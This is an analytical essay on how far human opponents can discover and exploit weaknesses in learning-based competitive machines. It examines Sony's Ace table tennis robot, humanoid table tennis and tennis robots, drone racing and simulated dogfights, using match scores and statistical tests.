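### Other robots, with one player each

Game-by-game scores are available for two robots from late 2026, each playing against a single person. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to play table tennis. One policy chooses where on the table the next shot should land, and another moves the whole body to make the shot. They froze the second policy before training the first through self-play.

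The robot beat the same recreational player 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. If the scores are in the order played, the player's share of the points rose from 27% to 35% and then 45%. We would expect a rise like this if the player was learning, and both policies stayed the same throughout, but it could easily be luck. Even if the player hadn't improved, two games of this length would differ by as much as the first and third more than one time in four.

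The robot's design gives an opponent things to learn. It always aims its serve at the same target, and its model of the ball's flight ignores spin. During rallies it chooses among nine landing areas, tending to aim away from where its opponent is standing and away from its own previous target, which a person could learn to expect. The policy has no lasting model of its opponent, so it could not detect that the person had learned this.

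Dong and colleagues acknowledge that results against a single recreational opponent provide little evidence of how the robot would fare against other people. *HITTER* (2025), an earlier humanoid table tennis project, has the same limitation and leaves playing skilled opponents, and adapting to them, to future work.

The other robot plays Klask, a tabletop game in which each player uses a magnet under the board to move a small striker and knock a ball into the opponent's goal. In *KlaskTron*, Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues (2026) trained the robot's policy by self-play against earlier versions. A recreational player won nine of ten games against the robot, losing only the third.

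The seven straight wins after that loss are weak evidence of learning, because the person had also won the first two games. The length of the games shows no trend either. They averaged 31.2 seconds over the first five and 31.4 over the last five, and the tenth was the longest. The robot often chose a suitable direction for its shot but missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres, so its opponent could win without learning anything about how it played.

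### When the weakness is visible

People may find a robot's weaknesses faster when everyday physics reveals them. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) had 25 people try to snatch objects from a robot arm. The arm was simulated and learned as they played, so the study did not test people against a physical robot with a fixed policy, but it did record how each person searched for weaknesses.

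Whenever the arm picked up an object, the participant used a keyboard to pull the object in one of six directions. Duan and colleagues set the force so that a pull would succeed against a weak grip and fail against a firm one. Each person had about 45 turns with one object over roughly ten minutes. The researchers told participants to make the robot fail but didn't tell them it was learning.

Some participants succeeded on their first try, including one who pulled a T-shaped object outwards. Another participant kept pulling a stick outwards until the arm learned to resist, then pulled it to the right until the arm learned to resist that too. A machine attacker working on the same stick wasted many turns on directions that couldn't work, because it had to discover by trial and error what the person could see.

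This advantage depended on the object. Almost any pull would dislodge the bottle from a poor grip, so knowing some physics hardly mattered. Across all five objects, arms trained against people did not do significantly better than arms trained against the machine attacker.

A person can see that a robot is holding a stick by the wrong end, but not which posture will make a simulated humanoid's neural network misjudge its next step. Players couldn't see the underspin weakness in advance either, but they knew that underspin is hard to handle, so it was a natural thing to try.

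One participant also stopped using the pulls that gave the robot trouble and started helping it, against the instructions. Researchers who measure exploitability with volunteers can't assume that everyone is trying to win.

### The problem of beatable opponents

None of these experiments tested a superhuman robot. Even the humanoid, which won all its games, faced only one recreational player.

A player's improvement means different things depending on how strong the robot is. An intermediate player who loses to DeepMind's robot and then beats it may only have reached their normal level. If the same player began to beat a robot that defeated every professional, ordinary improvement would be very unlikely to explain it.

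Learning may also be harder against a much stronger opponent. A person who loses every rally within two strokes gets little chance to see how the robot handles a long one, and has few successes to build on. Researchers could adapt the curriculum idea from the Go attack by starting people against a slowed-down robot and raising its speed as they improve. However, people might be unable to exploit a flaw at full speed that they found at low speed.

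Developers can also make a strong robot harder for opponents to study. Sony's table tennis robot Ace beat eight of nine professionals in the spring of 2026, according to *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and Torrente, 2026). *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (2026) reports that the robot's developers added ball tosses from both sides, which made its serves more varied and harder for players to adapt to.

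## Sony's table tennis robot against elite and professional players

The matches played by Ace, Sony AI's table tennis robot, are the strongest test so far of a machine-learning robot against people under a sport's official rules. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Ace went from playing strong amateurs to playing an Olympic medallist. Nearly all of its opponents were facing it for the first time, so the published matches are much better evidence of how well Ace plays against people new to it than of how it would do against someone who had studied it.

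*Outplaying elite table tennis players with an autonomous robot* (Dürr, El Gheche and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of Ace that played in April 2025. The court, balls and table met the international federation's standards, and two licensed umpires judged each match. The matches followed international rules, except that the first player to reach 11 points won the game, even from 10–10, as in Japan's professional league. Ace also tossed the ball with the same arm that held its racket, which the rules permit for players whose disability prevents a normal toss.

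### Seeing the ball and reaching it

Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, with an average error of 3 millimetres. Three other cameras follow the ball through moving mirrors and measure its spin by tracking the logo printed on it. Their average error is about 25 radians per second, which is small compared with the roughly 1,000 a heavily spun ball can reach.

Ace's delay is about 20 milliseconds, according to the paper's *Supplementary Information*. Locating the ball takes 10.2 milliseconds, choosing a movement takes 5, and getting the motors to respond takes another 5. The equivalent figure for young elite players is 232 milliseconds. This comparison somewhat overstates Ace's advantage, because good players read their opponent's body and begin to move before the ball leaves the racket.

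Ace's rally policies receive no information about the opponent's body. Their inputs are the last 15 measurements of the ball's position and spin, the state of the robot's own joints and, for some policies, the kind of shot to play. Players can therefore trouble these policies only with the shots they hit. A fake backswing has no effect, and neither would contortions like those that made the simulated humanoids fall over.

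The arm has eight joints and covers an area 3.6 metres square. Every 32 milliseconds, the policy chooses the position and speed each joint should reach 32 milliseconds later. A separate program checks whether the movement would make the robot hit the table or itself. If so, the arm follows a safe path to rest, even if that means missing the ball.

According to the supplement, Ace returns balls less well when they come too close to its base, because its arm has less freedom to move when folded. Sony partly addressed this with a second network, the prepare policy, which chooses where the arm should wait between shots.

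### Training for good returns

Sony trained Ace's rally policies in simulation, in episodes that start with a ball flying towards the robot and end when the robot hits or misses it. Of the starting balls, 36% came from a model of elite players' shots, 18% from one of coaches' shots and 6% from one of beginners' shots. The other 40% were synthetic and covered the whole range of the human ones, including combinations of speed and spin that people seldom produce. This should give Ace some protection against strange shots, whereas DeepMind's robot practised on balls that people had already hit.

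A policy earns a little for getting its racket near a ball it misses, more for touching the ball, and most for returning it. For the policy that Ace used most often in April 2025, the reward for a successful return is roughly

3 + a·A + s·S + η·V + (1 − η)·H

minus a penalty for rotating the racket quickly. A is higher the closer the ball lands to its target, S is its topspin (negative for backspin), V is its speed on landing, and H is higher the closer it passes to a chosen height over the net. The weights a and s change from shot to shot, so one policy can learn to aim, to play topspin or to play backspin. The factor η is near 1 for topspin shots and falls towards 0 as s calls for more backspin, which lets the policy learn slow, low slices.

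Nothing in this formula depends on what the opponent does next. A return that sets up an easy attack scores the same as one that wins the point if both land with the same speed, spin and placement. Dürr and colleagues explain that they had no realistic model of how people play, so they could not train Ace to win points and had to use the quality of single returns instead.

Sony AI president Michael Spranger says in the company's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) that the robot "plays against itself to improve", but the training described in the paper involves no opponent. Ace therefore avoids the cycling that can occur in self-play, but its rally policies have never practised against anyone trying to beat them.

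### Variety without a model of the opponent

The rally policies are frozen during a match, and Ace has no model of its opponent. If a player wins five points in a row with the same shot, the policies respond to the sixth exactly as they did to the first.

To vary Ace's play in the April 2025 matches, Sony trained ten policies with different rewards and chose among them in four ways. In some games, Ace used a single policy, often with randomly chosen targets and spins. In others, it picked a policy before each shot, either at random or to suit the incoming ball's spin. The fourth and most elaborate method used a model trained on other elite players' matches to predict which shot was most likely to win, given the ball and the opponent's racket.

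Ace chose its serves from a library. A search program generated them in simulation, and expert players then tried to return them from the real robot. Against elite opponents, Ace chose serves that it had not used recently and that had different spin from the recent ones. It used about 13 different serves in a match, each 1.88 times on average, so a receiver rarely faced the same serve a third time.

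Against professionals, Ace chose its serves by weighted random selection. Each serve's weight started from the experts' rating of its difficulty, then rose when Ace won the point and fell when it lost. This was the only part of Ace's play that adapted during a match. Against the elite players, Ace won 16 points directly from its serve and they won 8 from theirs. Against the professionals, Ace won 4 and they won 7. According to the supplement, the two groups' different skill levels make it hard to say which way of choosing serves was better.

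Ace has no memory of the rally, which both helps and hurts it. Table tennis players often serve short several times to draw an opponent forward, then serve long. This can't work on Ace because its policy doesn't adapt to the short serves. But the policy also doesn't adapt to a shot that keeps beating it, so a person who found a winning shot could keep using it.

### April 2025

Dürr and colleagues define elite players as competitive athletes with more than ten years of intensive training, and professionals as players in recognised professional leagues. Ace won three of its five best-of-three matches against elite players, and seven of the 13 games. It lost both best-of-five matches against professionals, taking one game from Minami Ando and none from Kakeru Sone.

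Ace won mainly through consistency. People won points with faster and more heavily spun balls than they usually hit, but Ace's winning shots were much like its other successful returns. It returned more than 75% of balls at spins of up to 450 radians per second. Its return rate fell noticeably for balls faster than 16 metres per second, and so did the human players' rate.

The players warmed up with another person and then had only two minutes with the robot, Ace. During that time it returned every ball to the same place with moderate topspin, which showed them very little about how it would play in the match.

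The elite players did not clearly improve from game to game. The published totals imply that Ace won three of the five first games, two of the five second games and two of the three third games. After every first game, Ace switched either to a different policy or to a different way of choosing among policies, so anything players had learned in the first game may have been less useful in the second. In two games Ace changed method partway through, once after the human player called a time-out, and this hurt its performance, according to the supplement.

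According to the paper, all seven opponents were facing the robot for the first time. But Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*, which lists the players, says that Mizuki Akagawa had faced Ace before the April 2025 matches. It lists five elite players for that tournament, including Akagawa, so one of the five had probably faced an earlier version.

Several people on the same list have played Ace more than once. Miyu Sasaki has returned for multiple matches since April 2025, Akito Saeki played in both April and December, and the coach Yamato Kawamata has been challenging Ace since late 2023. Their results over time would be better evidence of exploitability than any first match. However, Sony AI's announcement (2026) gives December results only for four new players. Ace beat both elite players among them and one of the two professionals.

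### Nine sessions with professionals

Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the score of every game in nine sessions between February and April 2026. Eight professionals each played several best-of-three matches in a day, and one of them, Shiomi, came back for a second session. Ace won 17 of the 24 matches and 59% of the points.

The table shows the share of points that each player won in each match. The men's and women's rankings are separate lists.

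| Player | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won | Player's share of points, match by match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | February 17 | 3 of 3 | 33%, 44%, 37% |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | February 26 | 3 of 4 | 31%, 53%, 41%, 34% |
| Ono | 296 (men) | March 4 | 0 of 3 | 58%, 65%, 67% |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | March 18 | 2 of 2 | 44%, 21% |
| Okano | 179 (men) | March 18 | 2 of 2 | 31%, 12% |
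| Kihara | 13 (women) | March 25 | 3 of 3 | 15%, 27%, 44% |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | March 25 | 1 of 3 | 19%, 58%, 50% |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | March 25 | 1 of 2 | 54%, 41% |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | April 21 | 2 of 2 | 29%, 31% |

If players quickly learned to exploit Ace, their share of the points should rise during a session. In their first sessions, six of the eight players won a larger share in their last match than in their first, and two won a smaller share. The average rise was about 6 percentage points, but the standard error was also about 6, so there may have been no real improvement across the group.

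Ryuzaki's results are the best evidence of learning. He lost his first match 11–3, 11–2, then won the next two. He took 5 of the 27 points in the first match and 49 of the 92 in the others. If his chance of winning a point had stayed the same, a change this large would occur about one time in 400. But his is the most striking result among eight players, and the chance that at least one of the eight would show such a change is about one in 50. He probably adapted in some way. But he and Ace won 27 points each in the third match, which looks more like a strong player getting used to an odd opponent than like someone who had found a shot the robot couldn't handle.

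Kihara's share also rose with each match, from 15% to 44%. She won her first game against Ace in the third match but lost the match. Okano did worse over time, losing 11–5, 11–5 and then 11–0, 11–3.

Shiomi is the only professional in the table who played a second session. Ace won 75% of their matches in February and 100% in March, and her share of the points fell from 41% to 34%. She evidently didn't find a winning strategy in the twenty days between sessions. The drop in her share of points is about one standard error, though, and Sony may have improved Ace in the meantime.

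Ono won all six of his games, although his best ranking was the lowest of the four men's. Two weeks later Okano, who was ranked well above him, won only 13 of 57 points. If Okano would normally beat Ono, then the results form a cycle in which Ono beats Ace, Ace beats Okano, and Okano beats Ono. Such a cycle would suggest that Ono exploited a weakness in Ace rather than that he was simply the stronger player. However, world rankings only roughly predict who would win a particular match, and Ace may have changed during those two weeks. Sony offers video highlights of one of Ono's games but doesn't explain how he won, although his session is the most likely to contain an exploit.

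Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic team silver medallist and the highest-ranked of the eight at her peak, thought Ace could reach the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a man with a better serve or more power could break through its defence. The results in the table fit her view well, as Ace won 13 of its 14 matches against women and 4 of its 10 against men. Sony also measured far more spin from the new professionals than from Ace's opponents in April 2025, and more than Ace could produce. Winning with more spin and power is good table tennis and doesn't require special knowledge of the robot.

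The first five sessions in the table were internal assessments without external umpires. This probably had little effect on the results, since Ace won 10 of 14 matches in those sessions and 7 of 10 in the others, but it did affect what the public heard first. Sony's April announcement said Ace had beaten all three new professionals at least once in March, which was true of the umpired session. Ono's three wins that month were not made public until June.

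### The knuckle serve

The clearest report of a specific weakness comes from Rui Takenaka, an elite player who has won and lost matches against Ace. In an account carried by the Indian news site Onmanorama, Takenaka said that Ace's returns of serves with complex spin also had complex spin and were hard to deal with. When Takenaka used a knuckle serve, which has little or no spin, Ace returned a simpler ball that was easier to attack. Takenaka thought this was the key to winning.

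The way a ball rebounds may be part of the explanation. In Dürr and colleagues' contact model, a returned ball's spin comes partly from the racket's movement and partly from the spin the ball already had. Apart from small corrections, spin around the axis perpendicular to the racket's face does not change. The robot's return of a complicated serve therefore tends to be complicated too, but when a serve has no spin, the robot has to create all the spin itself.

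The same physics applies to human receivers, but they have a reason to avoid returns that the server would find easy, and a good player who recognises a spinless serve can attack it. Ace's training did not directly discourage easy returns, because each practice episode ended before the server's next shot.

Measures of Ace's overall performance could easily miss this weakness. Takenaka said that Ace returned knuckle serves in a way that helped the server, not that it failed to return them. Those returns would count as successes in the April 2025 figures, so someone looking for balls that Ace fails to return would not have found the weakness.

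The knuckle serve also has the wide margin for error that a physical exploit needs. It is a standard serve, the server chooses when to use it, and it doesn't have to land on an exact spot. It is a better candidate for an exploit than the underspin that troubled DeepMind's robot, because a spinless serve normally gives the server little advantage unless the receiver mistakes it for a different serve.

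Still, the evidence is one player's explanation after the fact, in comments that Sony chose to release. Nobody has published how many knuckle serves Takenaka used, how many of those points Takenaka won, or which version of Ace was playing. Winners often credit the tactic they remember best. Sony's score sheets and ball-tracking data could settle the matter by showing whether Ace returned low-spin serves more slowly or with less spin, and whether servers won more of those points.

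### An opponent that is hard to read

Other players found it hard even to look for weaknesses. Mayuka Taira, a professional who lost to Ace in December 2025, said that she couldn't read its reactions and so couldn't sense which shots gave it trouble. Ace doesn't frown, hesitate or stand differently for the next serve, as a person might after struggling with one.

Hirano said that against a person, she can guess where they expect the next serve and send it somewhere else, or attack harder when they seem discouraged. She found no way to do either against Ace, which she said "just resets" after a mistake.

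She also had trouble predicting its shots. Many players are still moving when they hit the ball, which partly reveals where it will go. Ace gets into position early, stops, and then hits. Hirano compared this to the strongest human players, who never look busy.

These remarks are about psychology and body language, but players can find weaknesses in other ways. Takenaka's discovery came from watching the ball, which is just as visible when a robot hits it. Taira and Hirano each had at most one session with Ace, so they may have been describing how it feels to lose a cue they normally rely on before learning to use others.

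Ace also tends to hit the ball sooner after the bounce than people do, even when stepping back from the table would be better. Peter Dürr, who leads the project, says that this emerged from training and that the team doesn't particularly like it, because it may narrow the range of shots Ace can play. An opponent could learn to expect the early timing, but it is unknown whether anyone can exploit it, since hitting early also leaves the opponent less time.

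### What a first meeting can reveal

A player could try to find weak points from results alone, by using a serve repeatedly and counting the points won. Suppose the player normally wins half the points on their own serve, and one particular serve wins a larger share p. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there isn't one, the number of points needed on that serve is roughly

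n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

| True win rate of the serve | Points needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 153 |
| 65% | 67 |
| 75% | 23 |
| 90% | 8 |

In a match between otherwise even players, a serve that wins 65% of its points would give an advantage far larger than the margin that usually separates professionals. But confirming that advantage takes about 67 points, all played on that serve.

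Testing one serve properly takes about 67 points on serve, more than a player gets in a single match. In April 2025, the elite players served 110 times over five matches, an average of 22 per match, and the two professionals averaged 34. The 2026 sessions were longer because players had several matches. Shiomi's first session had 175 points, of which she would have served about 87, so she could have tested one serve properly if she had used little else. Hirano's whole session had 63 points, with about 32 on her serve, too few to test even one. Comparing five serves this carefully would take around 335 points on serve, or about 15 matches of the length the elite players had.

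This standard is stricter than a competitor needs. A player wants to win the next point and can favour whatever has worked so far. Suppose a player tries two serves for ten points each, one that wins half the time and one that wins 65%. The better serve would be ahead about two times in three. The player would often switch to it for good reason, though far from sure it was better, and would sometimes abandon it after an unlucky start.

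A player can learn which serves trouble the robot much faster by watching its returns than by counting points. As an invented example, suppose Ace returns 80% of knuckle serves weakly and 30% of other serves weakly. A player who already has a feel for the 30% figure could detect the difference from about seven knuckle serves, by checking whether at least five came back weak. Each serve provides this information whoever wins the point, while the result of the point also depends on the rest of the rally.

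This may be how Takenaka noticed the pattern. An experienced player who knows what a weak return looks like can learn more from a dozen serves than a beginner could from hundreds. But the method works only for weaknesses that players can see. If a certain placement made Ace slightly late two shots afterwards, a player would be unlikely to notice the connection during a match.

Ace's variety slows both methods. When the robot chooses randomly among several shots, its replies to the same serve differ, so a player needs to see more of them to find the pattern. But random choice doesn't remove a weakness that all the options share. If every policy produces a simple return from a spinless ball, choosing among them at random changes where the ball goes but doesn't make the return harder to attack.

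### Retraining between matches

Sony changed Ace substantially between April 2025 and the spring of 2026, mostly by retraining it. Its policies now train on shots from the April 2025 matches and from later internal sessions with professionals. A single, larger network has replaced the collection of rally policies. It can aim left, right or down the middle, with topspin, backspin or no constraint on spin, and Ace samples from these nine kinds of shot during a match.

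Training on match data can fix weaknesses that opponents have found, even if the engineers never identify them. When a player wins points with an unusual shot, it is added to the training data and the next version trains on it. A player who tries the same shot a month later may face a robot that has practised returning it thousands of times in simulation. Guilherme Jorge Maeda, who leads the evaluation of Ace's performance, says that the team learns something from every new opponent and that some reveal flaws "that weren't visible before".

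One such flaw was that the simulator overestimated how much air resistance slows very fast shots, so it predicted they would drop sooner than they do. Shots that landed on the simulated table went too far on the real one. The team discovered this only when Ace began playing people strong enough for such hard smashes to matter. Sony updated its models of the ball's flight and its contact with the table and racket before the 2026 matches, though Dürr said there were still small mismatches on extreme smashes.

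Sony also worked on the arm's difficulty with awkward balls. A new reward encourages the policy to predict the ball's path and move early to a place where the arm can move freely when it hits. Lighter parts and stronger motors help it get there. Hirano felt that Ace was already waiting wherever she hit the ball, which suggests that these changes worked, at least against her shots.

It isn't known whether Sony has closed the gap that Takenaka described. Sony doesn't mention knuckle serves in its list of changes. If Takenaka's serves were in the new training data, Ace has practised returning them, and the option to specify topspin or backspin may produce livelier returns. But Sony doesn't list training on whole points. As long as each episode ends with Ace's shot, training doesn't directly discourage returns that are legal and well placed but easy to attack.

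Peter Stone, Sony's chief scientist, divides playing ability into skill, tactics and strategy. He says that reinforcement learning has been applied mostly to skill, meaning how to move and strike the ball, and that there is still room to improve tactics and strategy. Dürr, another Sony scientist, told the press that professionals are very good at adapting to opponents and finding their weaknesses, and that his team is working on this.

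Retraining also makes the published results harder to interpret. Ace was much stronger in March 2026 than in April 2025, and Gizmodo's *Watch Sony’s AI Robot Compete With—and Beat—Elite Table Tennis Players* quotes Dürr's team on the robot's faster shots and more aggressive placement near the table's edge. A returning player who does no better than before may still have learned a lot about how the earlier version played, or may have learned nothing.

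Hirano's matches on April 21, 2026 are the latest that Sony has published. Sony AI's highlights for June repeat the spring results and add no new ones. Other robots have since played table tennis, but not in comparable matches. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot from the Chinese company AgiBot rallied with Ding at a ceremony in Beijing on August 22. This was a demonstration, so she had no reason to look for shots that the robot couldn't return.

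Hirano said that Ace was good enough for top players to practise with, and that some would probably want one at their training halls. A player who served to it 200 times a day could detect a serve with a 60% win rate in one day and test dozens of serves in a few months, as long as Sony didn't change the robot's policy.

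## Drone racing, air combat and other contests with machines

The more an opponent can change what a machine has to deal with, the more chances they have to lead it into situations it handles badly. A human drone racer can change little, because the pilot and the machine mostly just share a track and the gates don't move. In a dogfight, the machine has to respond to the pilot's manoeuvres. Curling and tennis lie somewhere in between. In most of these contests, though, people have had very little time to look for the machine's weaknesses.

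| Machine | Meetings with people | Did its policy change? | Chance to study it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, racing drone, 2022 | 25 races, three pilots | No learning in flight | A week on the track, then seven to nine races each |
| Delft racing drone, 2025 | Three knockout rounds, three pilots | Not reported | No rematches |
| TII racing drone, 2026 | Nine heats, one pilot | Not reported | Between heats |
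| Curly, curling robot | Four matches | Adjusted to the ice | Not reported |
| Galbot humanoid, tennis, 2026 | One exhibition | Not reported | Not reported |
| Falco, simulated fighter, 2020 | Five fights, one pilot | Frozen | Between fights |
| X-62A, real fighter, 2023–24 | Two weeks of flights, then 10 or 12 set-ups in one flight | Several versions, swapped in the air | Not disclosed |
| Gripen E with Centaur, real fighter, 2025 | Several set-ups in one flight | Not reported | Not disclosed |

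### Swift against three champions

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a four-rotor drone that raced human champions using only its own camera and motion sensors. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper, or 15 of 25 overall. A drone exactly as good as the pilots would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five. Swift's best race time was half a second faster than any pilot's, so it was faster than its win record alone would indicate.

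Only two of the autonomous drone's ten losses happened because it was slower than its opponent. It hit the opponent's drone in four of the others and a gate in the remaining four.

Swift's policy receives 31 numbers. Fifteen describe the drone's own position, speed and tilt, twelve give the corners of the next gate, and four repeat its previous command. None of them describes the opponent, so a feint can't work on Swift, just as a fake backswing can't work on Ace's rally policies.

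An opponent can still get in Swift's way. Leonard Bauersfeld, one of Swift's developers, told Michigan Public (2023) that if a rival accidentally bumps the drone, "it has no idea how to handle this and crashes." Human pilots can often fly on after a crash, and the rules allowed them to. If neither drone could finish, the one that had flown further won. A collision therefore favoured a human pilot who was already ahead, but getting ahead was hard because Swift left the podium 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average and reached the first gate faster.

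The published figures cover only the races that Swift lost, so it isn't clear whether collisions favoured the pilots overall. A collision also put the pilot's own drone at risk.

An opponent could also exploit the way Swift always flies for the fastest expected time, whether it is winning or losing. Human pilots slow down once they have a clear lead. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that Swift may therefore take too much risk when ahead and too little when behind. But Swift lost only four of its 25 races by hitting a gate, so a pilot who just flew steadily and waited for it to crash would probably have lost most of the others.

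The pilots' week of practice mainly let them learn the track. Each flew more than 300 recorded laps, including those in races, which would have helped them against any opponent. They had far less experience of racing against Swift, and the published totals don't show whether they did better in their later races.

### Abu Dhabi, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, the best autonomous drones met the best human pilots in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. A drone from Delft University of Technology, described in *MonoRace* (2026), won. TU Delft reports that it beat three former world champions and reached 95.8 kilometres an hour. According to a Chinese newspaper report by 张 (2026), *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, the organisers designed the drone hardware and the track, so the software had to work with equipment and surroundings that its makers hadn't chosen.

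This was a stronger result than Swift's in that respect, but a knockout tournament is a poor way to look for exploits. A pilot who loses is out and can't use what they have just learned about the machine in another race against it. Later opponents could watch the earlier rounds, but they had little time to learn from them because the event lasted only two days.

The next season's final, in January 2026, gave one pilot more time against a machine. Minchan Kim of South Korea raced a drone built by the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi over the best of nine heats and won 5–4. DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026) gives the drone's best lap in a separate speed contest as 12.032 seconds, 0.8 seconds quicker than the Delft team's.

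Kim often let the drone take an early lead, then flew clean, controlled laps behind it, according to TII's own account of the event, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026). This paid off when the drone began to crash. In the deciding heat he pushed harder from the start, and the drone clipped a gate and didn't recover. Dajani writes that the drone was ahead of Kim during that heat, but DroneDJ reports that Kim was leading when the drone crashed.

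Kim's waiting is the closest thing to an exploit in any of these races. It takes little precision and relies on a difference between the opponents. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher at TII, said Kim had fallen and recovered, which her team's drone could not do.

But a pilot who only waits for the drone to crash can't win more heats than the drone loses that way. As a hypothetical example of when waiting is the better strategy, suppose a careful pilot crashes in 5% of heats and is always slower than the drone, while an all-out pilot crashes in 30% and is faster in 30% of the heats that both finish. If a heat in which both crash counts as a loss for the pilot, the two pilots' chances of winning are as follows.

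| How often the drone crashes | Careful pilot wins | All-out pilot wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of heats | 47.5% | 45.5% |
| 20% of heats | 19% | 31% |

Waiting is slightly better against the fragile drone and much worse against the reliable one. Engineers could therefore remove this exploit by making the drone crash less, even if they never noticed anyone using it. Nine heats are too few to tell how much the plan helped Kim, especially since he seems to have dropped it for the last one.

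Flying close to the drone might have worked too. Al Shehhi said that disturbance from a nearby drone can affect her drone's sensors and make it lose control. When four autonomous drones raced together earlier that day, two clipped gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and only one finished. But turbulence affects human pilots too. Kim complained of "really dirty air" from the drones, and in the last heat he kept far enough away to avoid it.

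Neither Dajani nor Kaufmann and colleagues describe a pilot deliberately blocking, bumping or bluffing the machine. Pilots may not have wanted to risk their drones, or they may have raced as usual.

### Drones that respond to their rivals

*Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) points out that manoeuvres such as strategic blocking can win a drone race even though they add time. Training in time trials doesn't reward a policy for learning these manoeuvres or how to get past them.

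Later projects trained drones against one another. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) rewarded policies for winning the race, with no bonus for flying fast. The policies still learned to overtake and block, and the researchers moved them from simulation to real drones without further training.

*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones trained against a changing population of opponents, including past versions of themselves. The drones learned to block, to allow for the air disturbed by other drones, and to yield when overtaking was unsafe. They had half as many collisions as drones trained alone, and their lap times were competitive. They completed more than 90% of their races against expert human pilots.

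This should make bumping and crowding less effective, but it may create another weakness. Once a policy responds to its opponent, the opponent can influence it through their own movements, as the attackers did with the simulated humanoids. If a drone yields when a pass looks dangerous, a pilot might make it yield every time by flying every pass that way. This is only a guess, and the completion rate can't test it, because a drone that gave way at every gate would still finish all the races it lost.

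Full-size autonomous racing cars are still slower than human drivers, so whether drivers can learn to exploit them doesn't matter much yet. *AI is getting frighteningly close to matching F1 drivers around a circuit* (Maher, 2026) puts the gap at a few seconds.

### Curling and tennis

A curling team can limit its opponent's next shots by choosing where to leave its stones, but it can't hurry or touch the opponent. Won, Müller and Lee (2020) tested a curling robot called Curly in *An adaptive deep reinforcement learning framework enables curling robots with human-like performance in real-world conditions*. Curly won three of four official matches against expert teams, which included top-ranked women's teams and South Korea's national wheelchair reserve team.

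Curly's main difficulty was the ice, which changes throughout a match. The timing rules don't allow time for retraining, so its policy uses recent throws to correct the next one. This helps with a slow patch of ice, but not necessarily with an opponent who notices that Curly misses a certain kind of shot and keeps arranging the stones to force it. Such a plan would be slow to test because each attempt uses up a turn, and four matches offered few chances to try it.

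In tennis, a human opponent can force a robot to run as well as choose its next shot. On August 22, 2026, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Galbot played the former champion Zheng Jie at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026), an admiring article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls it a singles match but gives no score, so the event is best treated as an exhibition.

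At one point, Zheng sent over a high, looping ball. The robot had to move from side to side, lost its balance and landed flat on its back, then got up within seconds. A high ball is a low-risk shot, but it normally gives a good opponent time to attack. A robot that regularly fell over when it got one would have a serious weakness that opponents could easily exploit.

One fall doesn't show that this robot has the weakness. The fall may have been caused by the running before the shot, the court surface at that spot or bad luck. Zheng then moved the robot around in other ways, and it managed at least one impressive lunge. With a crowd watching, she had little reason to keep knocking it over. Hitting it twenty similar balls in a practice session would have been more informative than the whole match.

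Balance seems to be a general problem for humanoids in racket sports. Ping Luo led the University of Hong Kong's team in the robots' table tennis event at the same Games. Zhang (2026), in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*, cites the team as saying that balls landing very close to the net are among the hardest, because a robot that stretches too far may hit the table or fall. Any competent player can hit the ball short. DeepMind's table tennis arm had a related difficulty with low balls, but it was mounted on rails and could not fall over.

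### Five fights against Falco

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. The fights were simulated, but each side could attack the other continuously. DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020) reports that a program from Heron Systems beat the programs of seven other companies, then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot, identified only by his call sign, Banger.

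The conditions helped the program, Falco. It always had exact information about both aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans*, while Banger had to find his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. Each aircraft did damage by keeping the other inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long. Falco was extremely good at this and often scored hits as the two aircraft flew towards each other.

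Banger was also used to training rules, absent from the simulation, that forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or shoot from nearly head-on. He said that he might not be comfortable flying into those positions and that the AI would exploit this. If habits decided these fights, they were probably the pilot's.

DARPA didn't allow the programs to learn during the event, so Banger could adapt to a policy that stayed fixed. He started with standard tactics, then tried to learn from Falco's more aggressive flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that he survived longer each round, though he never hit Falco.

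If the order of the rounds made no difference, five survival times would have only a 1 in 120 chance of being in rising order. The increase may reflect learning or easier scenarios in the later rounds, since each round began from a different one. Repeating the first scenario at the end would have helped to separate the two explanations.

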